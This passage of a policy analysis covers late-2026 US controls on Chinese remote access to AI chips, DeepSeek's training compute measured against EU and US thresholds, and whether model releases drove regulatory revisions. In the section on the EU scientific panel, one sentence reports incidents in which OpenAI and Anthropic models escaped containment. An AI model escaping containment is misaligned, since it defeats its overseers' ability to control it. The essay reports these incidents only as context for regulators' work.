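An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre could rent out at most 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. It would take fewer of the newer chips to exceed it. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s would be enough, as would five of the large racks in which Nvidia sells them.

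DeepSeek's published figures show roughly what a skilled developer can do with that many chips. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. It reported using 512 H800s for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero and R1.

| | H800s | Combined TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,048 | 32.4 million | 2.7 times as much |
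| R1's reinforcement learning | 512 | 8.1 million | About two-thirds |

If DeepSeek had rented its chips from a single data centre abroad, the new limit would have applied to training V3 but not to the step that turned V3 into a reasoning model. The rule aims to stop companies in restricted countries from training advanced models, but such a company could download a published base model, rent 512 chips and train the model to reason without bringing the data centre near the limit.

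However, the rule counts all the chips that Chinese customers can access at a data centre, not just those used in one training run, so in one way it is stricter than the table suggests. If other Chinese customers rented 246 H100s at the same centre, DeepSeek's 512 would bring the total to 758, and the whole arrangement would need a licence.

The limit is more lenient in another way, because it doesn't account for how long the chips run. V3 used 2.788 million chip hours in total. At equal efficiency, the same work would have taken about 3,680 hours, or five months, on 757 chips, compared with about 57 days on DeepSeek's actual cluster. A company willing to wait could plausibly have trained V3 without exceeding the limit. It could also have run its smaller experiments at several unconnected data centres.

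The limit would therefore slow a developer like DeepSeek rather than stop it. It would be a greater obstacle to a company trying to train a much larger model or serve many millions of users, since both require thousands of chips for long periods. Dean Ball had argued in early 2025 for controls with this narrower aim.

The rule could not have affected DeepSeek's training runs. DeepSeek wrote that it trained V3 on its own cluster, and a control on chips rented abroad does not restrict chips that a Chinese company already owns.

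Several lawyers describe the new limit as strict because the Framework had let a buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, but that figure applied to shipments, while the new limit applies to rented access. The administration's own licences are a more revealing comparison, because they approved purchases on a far larger scale than the rentals it was now restricting. If the nearly 900,000 chips it approved for China had all been H200s, their combined TPP would have been over 14 billion, almost 1,200 times the limit for one data centre. Some of the approved chips were probably weaker, and many never arrived.

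One possible reason for the difference is that renting gave Chinese developers access to hardware that the administration still would not let them buy. Data centres in Malaysia could offer Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, while the H200 was the best chip that a company could buy for use in China with a licence.

### The dispute over legal authority

Export control law covers goods, software and technology, and renting out a computer abroad doesn't obviously export any of them. The bureau used to agree, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that a company selling computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have let it restrict cloud services, but Congress did not pass it.

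The bureau describes the rule as a logical extension of existing controls, because the American chips remain subject to US law after export. This defence is fairly strong for new sales, since governments often make exports conditional on how the buyer will use the goods, and a seller that can't promise a permitted use can decline to export the chips. The defence is weaker for a foreign data centre that bought its chips legally in 2024 and only now takes on a Chinese customer. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition the licences for such centres would lift.

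The bureau's October 2023 rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if the chips went elsewhere. The bureau now says that this phrase always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than 50% of the computing power. It invites companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

For instance, if a Malaysian data centre bought 10,000 H100s to rent 6,000 of them to a Chinese company, the exporter would, on the bureau's reading, have needed a licence since 2023. If the Chinese company were going to rent only 4,000, the old rule would not apply, but the new one would, because 4,000 chips far exceed its limit.

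A National Law Review article mocks the idea that the ban had always existed. The scepticism seems justified, because the bureau was still asking the public for ideas about rented computing in 2023, and later backed a bill to give it the power it now says it already had. The bureau could answer that the old rule covered only centres built mainly for Chinese customers, and that it wanted the bill to cover the others. No court has ruled on either claim.

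### Why the rule came in November

Officials had known about the gap since the first controls in 2022. The National Law Review called the new rule "long-awaited". A political scandal and an election seem to have affected the rule's timing more than its requirements.

The scandal concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. American authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether it smuggled some of them to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Megaspeed's head, an alleged Chinese spy. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The rule came out days after Huang's resignation (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Republicans had lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which weakened Trump's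 position against lawmakers who wanted tighter controls.

The administration was divided. The bureau's announcement includes an unusual line saying that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly disagreed with Lutnick over chip restrictions, although he later played down their differences.

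### China's response and the position in December

The day after the bureau filed the rule, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or the Communist Party.

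China could retaliate by restricting mineral exports again. Since late 2025 the two countries had followed an informal bargain in which the United States held back new technology restrictions and China kept selling it critical minerals. China had suspended its export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons, but the suspension was about to expire. If China let the curbs return, they could hurt American companies.

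Instead, China extended the suspension on 24 November. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes a researcher at the commerce ministry who said Beijing was having "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. Xi also had domestic reasons to avoid a dispute before the party's leadership congress in 2027. China does not appear to have taken any direct countermeasure against the rule by early December.

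Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told Fox News that week the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Trump also lobbied Nvidia to bring back Huang, a leading advocate of sales to China, and it did so within two weeks of his departure.

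Others in Washington were moving toward tighter controls. According to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. The Republican congressman Michael McCaul expected both parties to support a law on chip exports in the next Congress. Such a law could settle the dispute over the bureau's authority.

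Investors expected the rule to help Chinese chipmakers and hurt Chinese AI developers. On 17 November, shares in SMIC rose as much as 9%, while shares in the developers Minimax and Z.AI fell more than 6%. Some Chinese analysts expected the halt in H200 shipments to speed up China's move to domestic chips for running models. An open-source project already lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Huawei hardware. Training models on domestic chips remains harder, and one of the analysts named advanced lithography machines as China's main remaining bottleneck.

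In early December companies could still apply for licences to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia was not shipping any. Data centres abroad had until February to get licences for their Chinese customers, and the bureau had not shown how readily it would grant them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List.

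## Training compute as a measure of capability in the rules

Between October 2023 and January 2025, US and EU officials set several legal thresholds for training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and the AI Diffusion Framework all used such a threshold to identify the most powerful models. DeepSeek trained R1 with too little compute to cross the general threshold in any of them.

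### Why officials chose compute

Training compute appealed to governments mainly because developers can estimate it before training starts. A large training run can cost tens of millions of dollars, so developers plan it carefully and know roughly how many operations it will take. A government that wants a warning before a model's release has few other measures to use, since the model's abilities can be tested only after training and its number of users is unknown until release.

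Compute is also hard to hide. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a cloud company can record how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model or its data. A developer also can't easily stay below a threshold by training less, because with the same methods it would get a worse model. It could more easily make a model fail a particular benchmark without making it less capable. A high threshold also spares small firms, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million.

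In 2023, training compute was a good indicator of a model's ability. Researchers had found regular relationships, called *scaling laws*, between a model's training compute and its error in predicting text, and models with lower error usually did better on practical tasks. Compute is a weaker indicator of danger, which also depends on who uses a model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

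The EU's negotiators wrote a similar caution into the AI Act. Recital 111 describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of a model's capabilities, according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and describes the compute threshold as an initial one. Because the recital states this assumption, anyone can later compare it with the facts, but the recital sets no date for doing so.

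### Where each rule drew the line

| Rule | Line (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Models thought to be above it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | None known |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | The same reports | One |
| AI Act, agreed in December 2023 | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra |
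| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Export licence for unpublished weights | None known |

The American order introduced the first compute threshold in force, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). The threshold was aimed at future models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, a fifth of the order's threshold of 10²⁶. As late as July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above that threshold.

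The White House set a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as those of DNA and proteins. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from China, seems to have been the only model above it, and the order could hardly have compelled anyone there to report. Heim and Koessler were unsure that such a threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, which means many laboratories could exceed a low threshold, and data quality affects the tools' capabilities more than compute does.

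The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

Between late November and 7 December 2023, the EU negotiators lowered their training compute threshold from 10²⁶, the number in the American order, to 10²⁵. They also added an annex of criteria for designating other models, according to Euractiv reporting cited in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). They do not appear to have published any calculation behind the lower threshold.

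At a briefing after the deal, the Commission said the figure was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models. It also claimed that lawmakers had not considered whether the figure would apply to GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because GPT-4 and Gemini were the current generation and exceeded the figure only because the negotiators had lowered it.

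Observers disagreed about whether 10²⁵ was too high or too low. Hacker (2023), a law professor, put ChatGPT and Google's Bard at about 10²⁴ in a statement on 9 December. He cited a study by The Future Society, which expected compliance to cost roughly 1% of total development costs for models that size. On that estimate, the EU could have set a lower threshold without making compliance a large share of development costs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted the opposite problem in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He guessed that Mistral had already crossed the threshold and expected the EU to regulate far more companies than it had anticipated. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025.

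If Hacker's figure is right, two of the three releases that surprised governments, ChatGPT's first model and R1, were below the EU's training compute threshold. All three were below the American threshold.

### The estimate for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek built R1 on its general model V3, whose training compute anyone can estimate from two published numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters the model uses for each word piece, and D the number of word pieces in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each word piece. The model uses two to process the word piece, multiplying by the parameter and adding the result. The computer then uses about four more to work backwards through the network and calculate how the parameter should change.

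V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion word pieces, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the general American one. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip hours, about 5% of V3's total, which brings R1 to roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

This result depends heavily on the model's design. A model that used all of V3's 671 billion parameters for each word piece would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, six times the EU line. That model might also have been more capable, so the comparison may slightly exaggerate how much computation DeepSeek saved.

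A second method starts from the hardware. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest comparing the two methods as one way to check a developer's declaration. DeepSeek's chips can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the main part of V3's training took 2.664 million chip hours:

2.664 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴

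The first estimate is about 35% of this maximum, which is plausible because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. The estimate is only about 17% of what the chips could do with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic. All the figures come from DeepSeek, so the check doesn't rule out a false declaration. If a developer rented its computers, though, a regulator could ask the cloud company how many chip hours the developer used.

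The gap matters because DeepSeek published R1's weights under an open licence, and the EU exempts open models from most duties only if they fall below its compute threshold. If R1 had been above the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to test it adversarially and reduce systemic risks. R1's safeguards against such risks were weak, as its answers to Anthropic's questions about biological weapons showed.

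### Why developers need less training compute

#### Efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. A line meant to catch a fixed level of ability would have to fall at the same rate. About 13 months passed between the EU deal and R1's release, so the equivalent line in January 2025 would have been:

10²⁵ ÷ 2^(13/8) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴

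This is almost exactly V3's training compute. The close match is partly luck, because Epoch AI puts the halving time at roughly 5 to 14 months, which would place the figure anywhere between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 5.3 × 10²⁴. Even so, after about a year of ordinary progress, a developer could have stayed below the threshold and still trained a model as capable as those the negotiators wanted to cover. Heim and Koessler had foreseen this and considered it natural progress rather than evasion. That is a fair description of the developer's motives, but the regulator misses the model whatever the motive.

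#### Distillation

Training one model on another's answers can take very little compute. DeepSeek, for example, used about 800,000 examples to train a model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. If the examples averaged 5,000 word pieces and DeepSeek went through them twice, this took:

6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹

Alibaba had used far more compute to train the original Qwen model, but the extra training added less than one six-thousandth of the EU's compute threshold. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition in DeepSeek's tests, seven points below R1.

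The AI Act partly covers this case. Under Recital 111, the total includes operations used to generate synthetic training data, but the recital does not mention the much larger number used to train the model that produces the data. A developer that collected answers from a rival's chatbot would not know that larger number.

#### Computation at the time of use

R1 took only about 5% more chip time to train than V3, but its AIME score was about double V3's because it had learned to reason at length before answering. If V3 answers a question in 500 word pieces and R1 in 10,000, R1 performs about 20 times as many operations on the question, and none of them counts as training compute.

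Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU and US thresholds and the UK's emerging code of practice attach no duty to this kind of computation. He suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many times. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the comparison of V3 and R1 suggests the same pattern. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly argues that the EU threshold may miss the real source of a reasoning model's ability unless regulators interpret "cumulative compute" quite broadly.

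Lennart Heim changed his advice as the technology changed. In 2024 he and Koessler recommended counting only the first, large stage of training toward compute thresholds, because later stages usually added about 1% more computation. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. A year later, Erben, Heim and colleagues wrote that the link between compute in that first stage and capability had already weakened. They recommended counting all computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model, and added that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

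In 2023 there was good evidence that training compute tracked ability. In 2025 it was still the best number available before a model's release, according to Erben and colleagues, but it had become less informative. Compute is therefore a better example of a stale process model than the EU's 2021 proposal, which overlooked models that were already on sale.

### Should the line go up or down?

Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models in the world. For that purpose, the EU would have to raise its threshold as more models crossed it. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports this reading, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. The European Commission likewise expected the set of covered models to change over time, and described their developers as "a handful of companies", in *General-Purpose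 AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years.

A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, would need to lower the threshold instead, because that ability doesn't become safer when better models appear and gets cheaper to build every year. But a lower threshold would also cover many harmless models and many firms with no safety staff. Heim and Koessler add that the right level depends on how well society learns to defend itself, which could justify moving the threshold in either direction.

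No single compute threshold can both limit the rules to a few companies and cover models like R1. Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would select fewer companies but leave a model like R1 even further below it. Lowering it to 3 × 10²⁴ would have covered R1, but also many models that nobody considers dangerous.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold doesn't have to be accurate if it is only used to select models for a closer look. Heim and Koessler compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks. Counting users is a crude way to find harmful platforms, but it is easy and clear, and the detailed assessment comes afterwards. They argue that compute should trigger reports and tests, and that the results should determine which safeguards a developer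 needs.

Both governments roughly followed this approach. The American order mostly required reports. In the EU, a developer above the compute threshold can argue that its model's abilities do not create systemic risk, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

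This defence works well for models that a threshold catches by mistake, because their developers have a reason to object and a procedure for doing so. It works less well for models that a threshold misses, because their developers have no reason to come forward, so somebody else has to find those models. The American order had few means of finding them beyond the Commerce Department's power to change the technical conditions, and the department kept the 10²⁶ threshold when it proposed detailed rules in September 2024. The AI Act provides more ways to find such models.

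| Route in the AI Act | How it works | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of ability | A model qualifies if suitable tests show high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute | No agreed set of tests |
| Designation | The Commission can classify a model that has equivalent abilities or impact | None officially announced, as far as is known |
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a model | None made public, as far as is known |
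| Delegated act | The Commission can change the number or add benchmarks | Line still at 10²⁵ |

The EU AI Act would have allowed the Commission to consider R1. The criteria in its Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute used, benchmark results and reach. The law presumes that reach is high when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. R1 had 671 billion parameters and matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. The reach criterion could also cover a product like ChatGPT, which surprised governments more by its number of users than by its ability.

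*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins, as posing systemic risk, although its developer trained it with only about 10²⁴ operations. That was ten times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3 meets the first condition, but its main output is proteins.

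The Commission has given these powers a low priority. In February 2026 it postponed work on the criteria for designating models, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). The EU AI Act's *Recital 113* (2024) gives a scientific panel the job of alerting the AI Office to models that may warrant designation, but the panel did not exist when R1 came out. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026, and their remit includes classifying models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

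On 23 November 2026 the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no alert or designation, though a short news item might leave one out. The panel had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. Because its staff was small, the AI Office had good reason to start with the most capable models and with incidents that had already happened. As a result, nobody has yet tested whether the EU can find a dangerous model below its compute threshold.

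The threshold has not changed either. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵. The Commission must amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, taking into account developments including better algorithms. The negotiators thus provided a response in case their assumption failed, but not the schedule for checking it that Leveson and Thomas recommend. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a new figure.

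### Modified models

Developers often improve models that other companies have released, so the EU had to decide when a developer that does this becomes responsible as a provider. In an early working document, the AI Office proposed a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for modifications to the most capable models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The office knew of no existing modification that large.

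The final guidelines of July 2025 made the test relative. A company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The fixed amount, a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, applies only if the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out or estimate how much compute it took. That amount is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, as much as DeepSeek used to train V3.

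This test can miss gains in capability. Turning V3 into R1 took about 5% as much chip time as training V3, but doubled the model's AIME score. If another company had downloaded V3 and done the same work, it would have stayed far below the one-third threshold and would not have become the new model's provider.

A test based on behaviour would deal with this better. Another expert study for the Joint Research Centre proposes treating a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed enough. This would be harder to apply, because companies would have to agree on what to measure and then test the model again after each change. Compute is easier to measure, which is probably why the Commission kept it.

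### Newer laws

American states have kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added a test based on the developer's revenue. California's law of September 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that also covered models distilled from a larger covered model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Amendments later agreed with the governor brought New York's law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

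Revenue is easy to verify, and using it as a threshold spares small firms the heaviest duties, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. Neither state's law would probably have covered DeepSeek for R1, since training the model took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

China has no compute threshold for chatbots. Its filing duty depends on whether a service can influence public opinion, so the duty applied to DeepSeek regardless of how the company trained its models. An early draft of a general Chinese AI law, which Heim and Koessler cite, included training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", but China has not adopted such a law.

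From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the law's definitions, including the one based on 10²⁶ operations.

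## Did the surprises cause the revisions?

Governments revised their AI rules after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 came out, but the order of events doesn't show that the releases caused the revisions. The table gives the number of days from each release to the main revisions that followed, and lists what existed before the release.

| Release | Revision | Days | What existed before the release |
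|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Council of the EU's text, 6 December 2022 | 6 | The final wording |
| ChatGPT | China's draft rules, 11 April 2023 | 132 | Deep synthesis rules, signed five days before ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT | European Parliament's position, 14 June 2023 | 196 | Members' amendments on text generators |
| ChatGPT | China's Interim Measures, 10 July 2023 | 222 | The deep synthesis rules |
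| ChatGPT | EU deal, 8 December 2023 | 373 | The Council's wording |
| GPT-4 | Biden's executive order, 30 October 2023 | 230 | Two advisory documents |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Licence requirement for the H20 chip, 9 April 2025 | 79 | The chip rule of October 2023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | End of plans to enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, 13 May 2025 | 113 | Industry requests to withdraw it |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rule on rented chips, 19 November 2026 | 668 | A proposed rule on cloud customers |

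The Council's text has the shortest delay after a surprise, but ChatGPT can't have caused it because national officials had settled the wording before the launch. Each delay ends on the date of a vote, signature or publication, and officials may have settled the content much earlier.

The count also depends on which release it starts from. Biden's order came 230 days after GPT-4 and 334 days after ChatGPT. White House officials talked about ChatGPT more than GPT-4. Many governments were writing AI rules by then, so some were bound to finish soon after a model release. Any AI rule adopted in 2023, whatever its cause, came within 396 days of ChatGPT.

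Legal powers also affect how fast governments act, so officials can change their minds quickly even when the policy takes a long time to follow. Italy's data protection authority used an existing privacy law to temporarily block ChatGPT about 120 days after its launch. China's internet regulator, the CAC, could publish a draft without asking a legislature, while three EU institutions had to agree on a text.

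### A stricter test

There is a good case that a surprise forced a revision if four things are true:

1. The assumption that the release contradicted was on record beforehand.
2. The officials who made the change cited the release.
3. The change answers what was new about the release.
4. No earlier plan or rival cause explains the change as well.

Requiring a record of the assumption behind an old rule guards against hindsight, because almost any old rule can look naive to critics who know what happened next. Officials' statements help, but officials may cite a famous product to make a rule they had already planned look urgent, so the content of the change must also fit the surprise.

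In the table, a revision gets one point for each condition it meets and half a point where the evidence is mixed. It gets no points if officials had settled the text before the release. These scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could differ by half a point on many of them.

| Revision | On record | Cited | Answers the new fact | No equal rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 3 |
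| Parliament's position | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 3 |
| EU deal | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 2½ |
| Biden's order | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| H20 licence | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 2 |
| Framework shelved | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| China's Interim Measures | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Rule on rented chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Council's text | – | – | – | – | 0 |

No revision gets all four points. China's draft comes close because the CAC had just finished its deep synthesis rules, and nothing suggests that it already planned to write new ones within five months. The draft also covered what a chatbot says, which the older labelling duty could not control. But the older rules only implied that labels were enough, and the evidence for officials' reasons comes mainly from Matt Sheehan's research, not from a public statement.

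The 2021 proposal before Parliament contained the old assumption, and a lead negotiator said in March 2023 that provisions for systems like ChatGPT were still to come. But members had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, so they would probably have written something about it even without ChatGPT. Uuk credits ChatGPT with the political urgency behind Parliament's separate rules for foundation models, which is a weaker claim than saying it put the subject on the agenda. Parliament's article also did not take into account how many people used a model, although ChatGPT's reach was the newest thing about it.

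The EU deal's negotiators had Parliament's reasons and the Council's earlier work to draw on. They let the Commission consider how many business users a model had, which partly addresses the surprise about reach. But their main test was training compute, and ChatGPT's first model would not have met it if the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's estimate is right.

The content of Biden's order fits GPT-4 well, since the order addressed several dangers that OpenAI's testers had examined. The order gets no point for a lack of rival explanations, because ChatGPT, cloned voices, tests of Anthropic's models and Biden's regret about social media explain it just as well. It would score perhaps 2½ if counted as a response to ChatGPT rather than GPT-4.

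The H20 licence requirement is more likely than the two later American decisions to have been a response to R1. It restricted the data speeds that help a chip run reasoning models, which the 2023 rule had not limited. Soon after R1 came out, Rhodium Group thought the controls would probably spread to chips below the 2023 limits. But officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and OpenAI's o1 had shown the value of long reasoning four months before R1. The United States and China were also raising tariffs on each other the week the requirement was imposed.

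China's Interim Measures score low because they softened duties the CAC had written after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have contradicted those duties. ChatGPT may have contradicted the belief that China had caught up in AI, but that belief wasn't written into any rule.

### Rival causes

#### A new president

The change of president explains the end of the AI Diffusion Framework better than R1 does. On 13 January 2025, the day the Framework came out, the head of the Information Technology Industry Council urged the incoming administration to withdraw it, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Nvidia compared it unfavourably with the policies of Trump's first term, as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported the same day. So a week before R1 was released, opponents were already calling for the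 Framework's withdrawal, and the incoming president was likely to listen.

R1 may still have given them another argument, because it weakened the case for licensing the weights of private American models, though not the case for limiting chips in middle-group countries, since developers still needed chips. The bureau's stated reasons were about companies and foreign relations, not R1.

The change of president doesn't explain everything that followed, however. Trump's officials tightened controls on the H20 a month before they shelved the Framework, then loosened those controls in July.

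#### Lobbying and commercial interests

Lobbying explains the content of the revisions better than their timing. Chinese companies persuaded the CAC to relax duties that no developer could meet, and European companies helped to confine the heaviest duties to the largest models. Neither group wanted new rules, so their influence can't explain why officials started writing them. Lobbyists also brought the releases to officials' attention, sometimes to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cited R1 to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia's chief executive cited DeepSeek to argue for looser ones.

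Nvidia's sales, and the government's planned share of them, are a good explanation for the decisions to let China buy the H20 and H200. They don't explain the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 or the rule on rented chips, because both reduced Nvidia's sales.

#### Trade bargaining

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the return of the H20 to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which gives some official support to trade bargaining as a cause in that case. Bargaining is a poor explanation for the rule on rented chips. The government issued that rule as Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026), and China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries. A government that cared mainly about the truce would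 have waited, so bargaining may explain why the rule took so long, but not why it came when it did.

#### Plans already under way

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy at Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rented-chip rule to the controversy over Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The controversy can't be the whole explanation, because The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported in late August 2026, more than two months before Huang resigned, that a small group of officials was already working on the rule. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on the same subject in January. The scandal probably helped supporters of an existing plan win an argument inside the administration.

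### Four explanations from political science

Several theories compete with the idea that governments revise rules when they learn that their beliefs are wrong. The American political scientist John Kingdon set out one in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He describes three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and changes in the public mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which advocates can connect a proposal to a pressing problem or a political opportunity. Advocates often have the proposal first and wait for a suitable problem.

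Kingdon's theory explains the rented-chip rule well. Representative Michael Lawler had introduced his bill in 2025, officials were already working on a draft, and then an election and a scandal weakened the opponents of tighter controls. These events could lead to the rule without anyone learning anything new about AI. The theory also fits the end of the Framework, since a new administration is a typical opportunity for opponents of the previous one's rules.

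A weakness of Kingdon's theory is that almost any revision looks in hindsight like the result of a policy window, because a historian can usually find a problem, a proposal and a political change somewhere in the previous year. The theory is also better at explaining why officials acted than what they wrote. It would not have predicted that Chinese officials would abandon a demand for truthful training data, whereas a corrected belief about how language models work explains that change directly.

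The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied *focusing events*, typically disasters such as oil spills and earthquakes, in *After Disaster* (1997). These are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of it, affect a particular area or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. ChatGPT's launch fits this definition awkwardly because it was sudden and public but had no obvious victims.

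R1 fits Birkland's idea better because of the stock market reaction. DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month, but few American politicians reacted until Nvidia's shares fell. The fall tied the news to a specific date and a group of people who had lost money. Birkland's idea explains this burst of attention, but attention alone did not produce a rule that named DeepSeek or dealt with how it had trained its models.

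The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others use the term *pacing problem* for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. The gap looks larger when measured to the day a duty begins to apply. China's Interim Measures began to apply 258 days after ChatGPT's release. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply after 976 days, and the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Gstrein and colleagues argue that the AI Act marks a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, which may ease the worry that regulators always lag. The Act lets the Commission respond to new models without new legislation, but so far the Commission has kept the compute threshold at its 2023 level.

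The pacing problem describes a delay but doesn't explain what ends it or why a government would withdraw a rule, as American officials did with the Framework and Biden's order.

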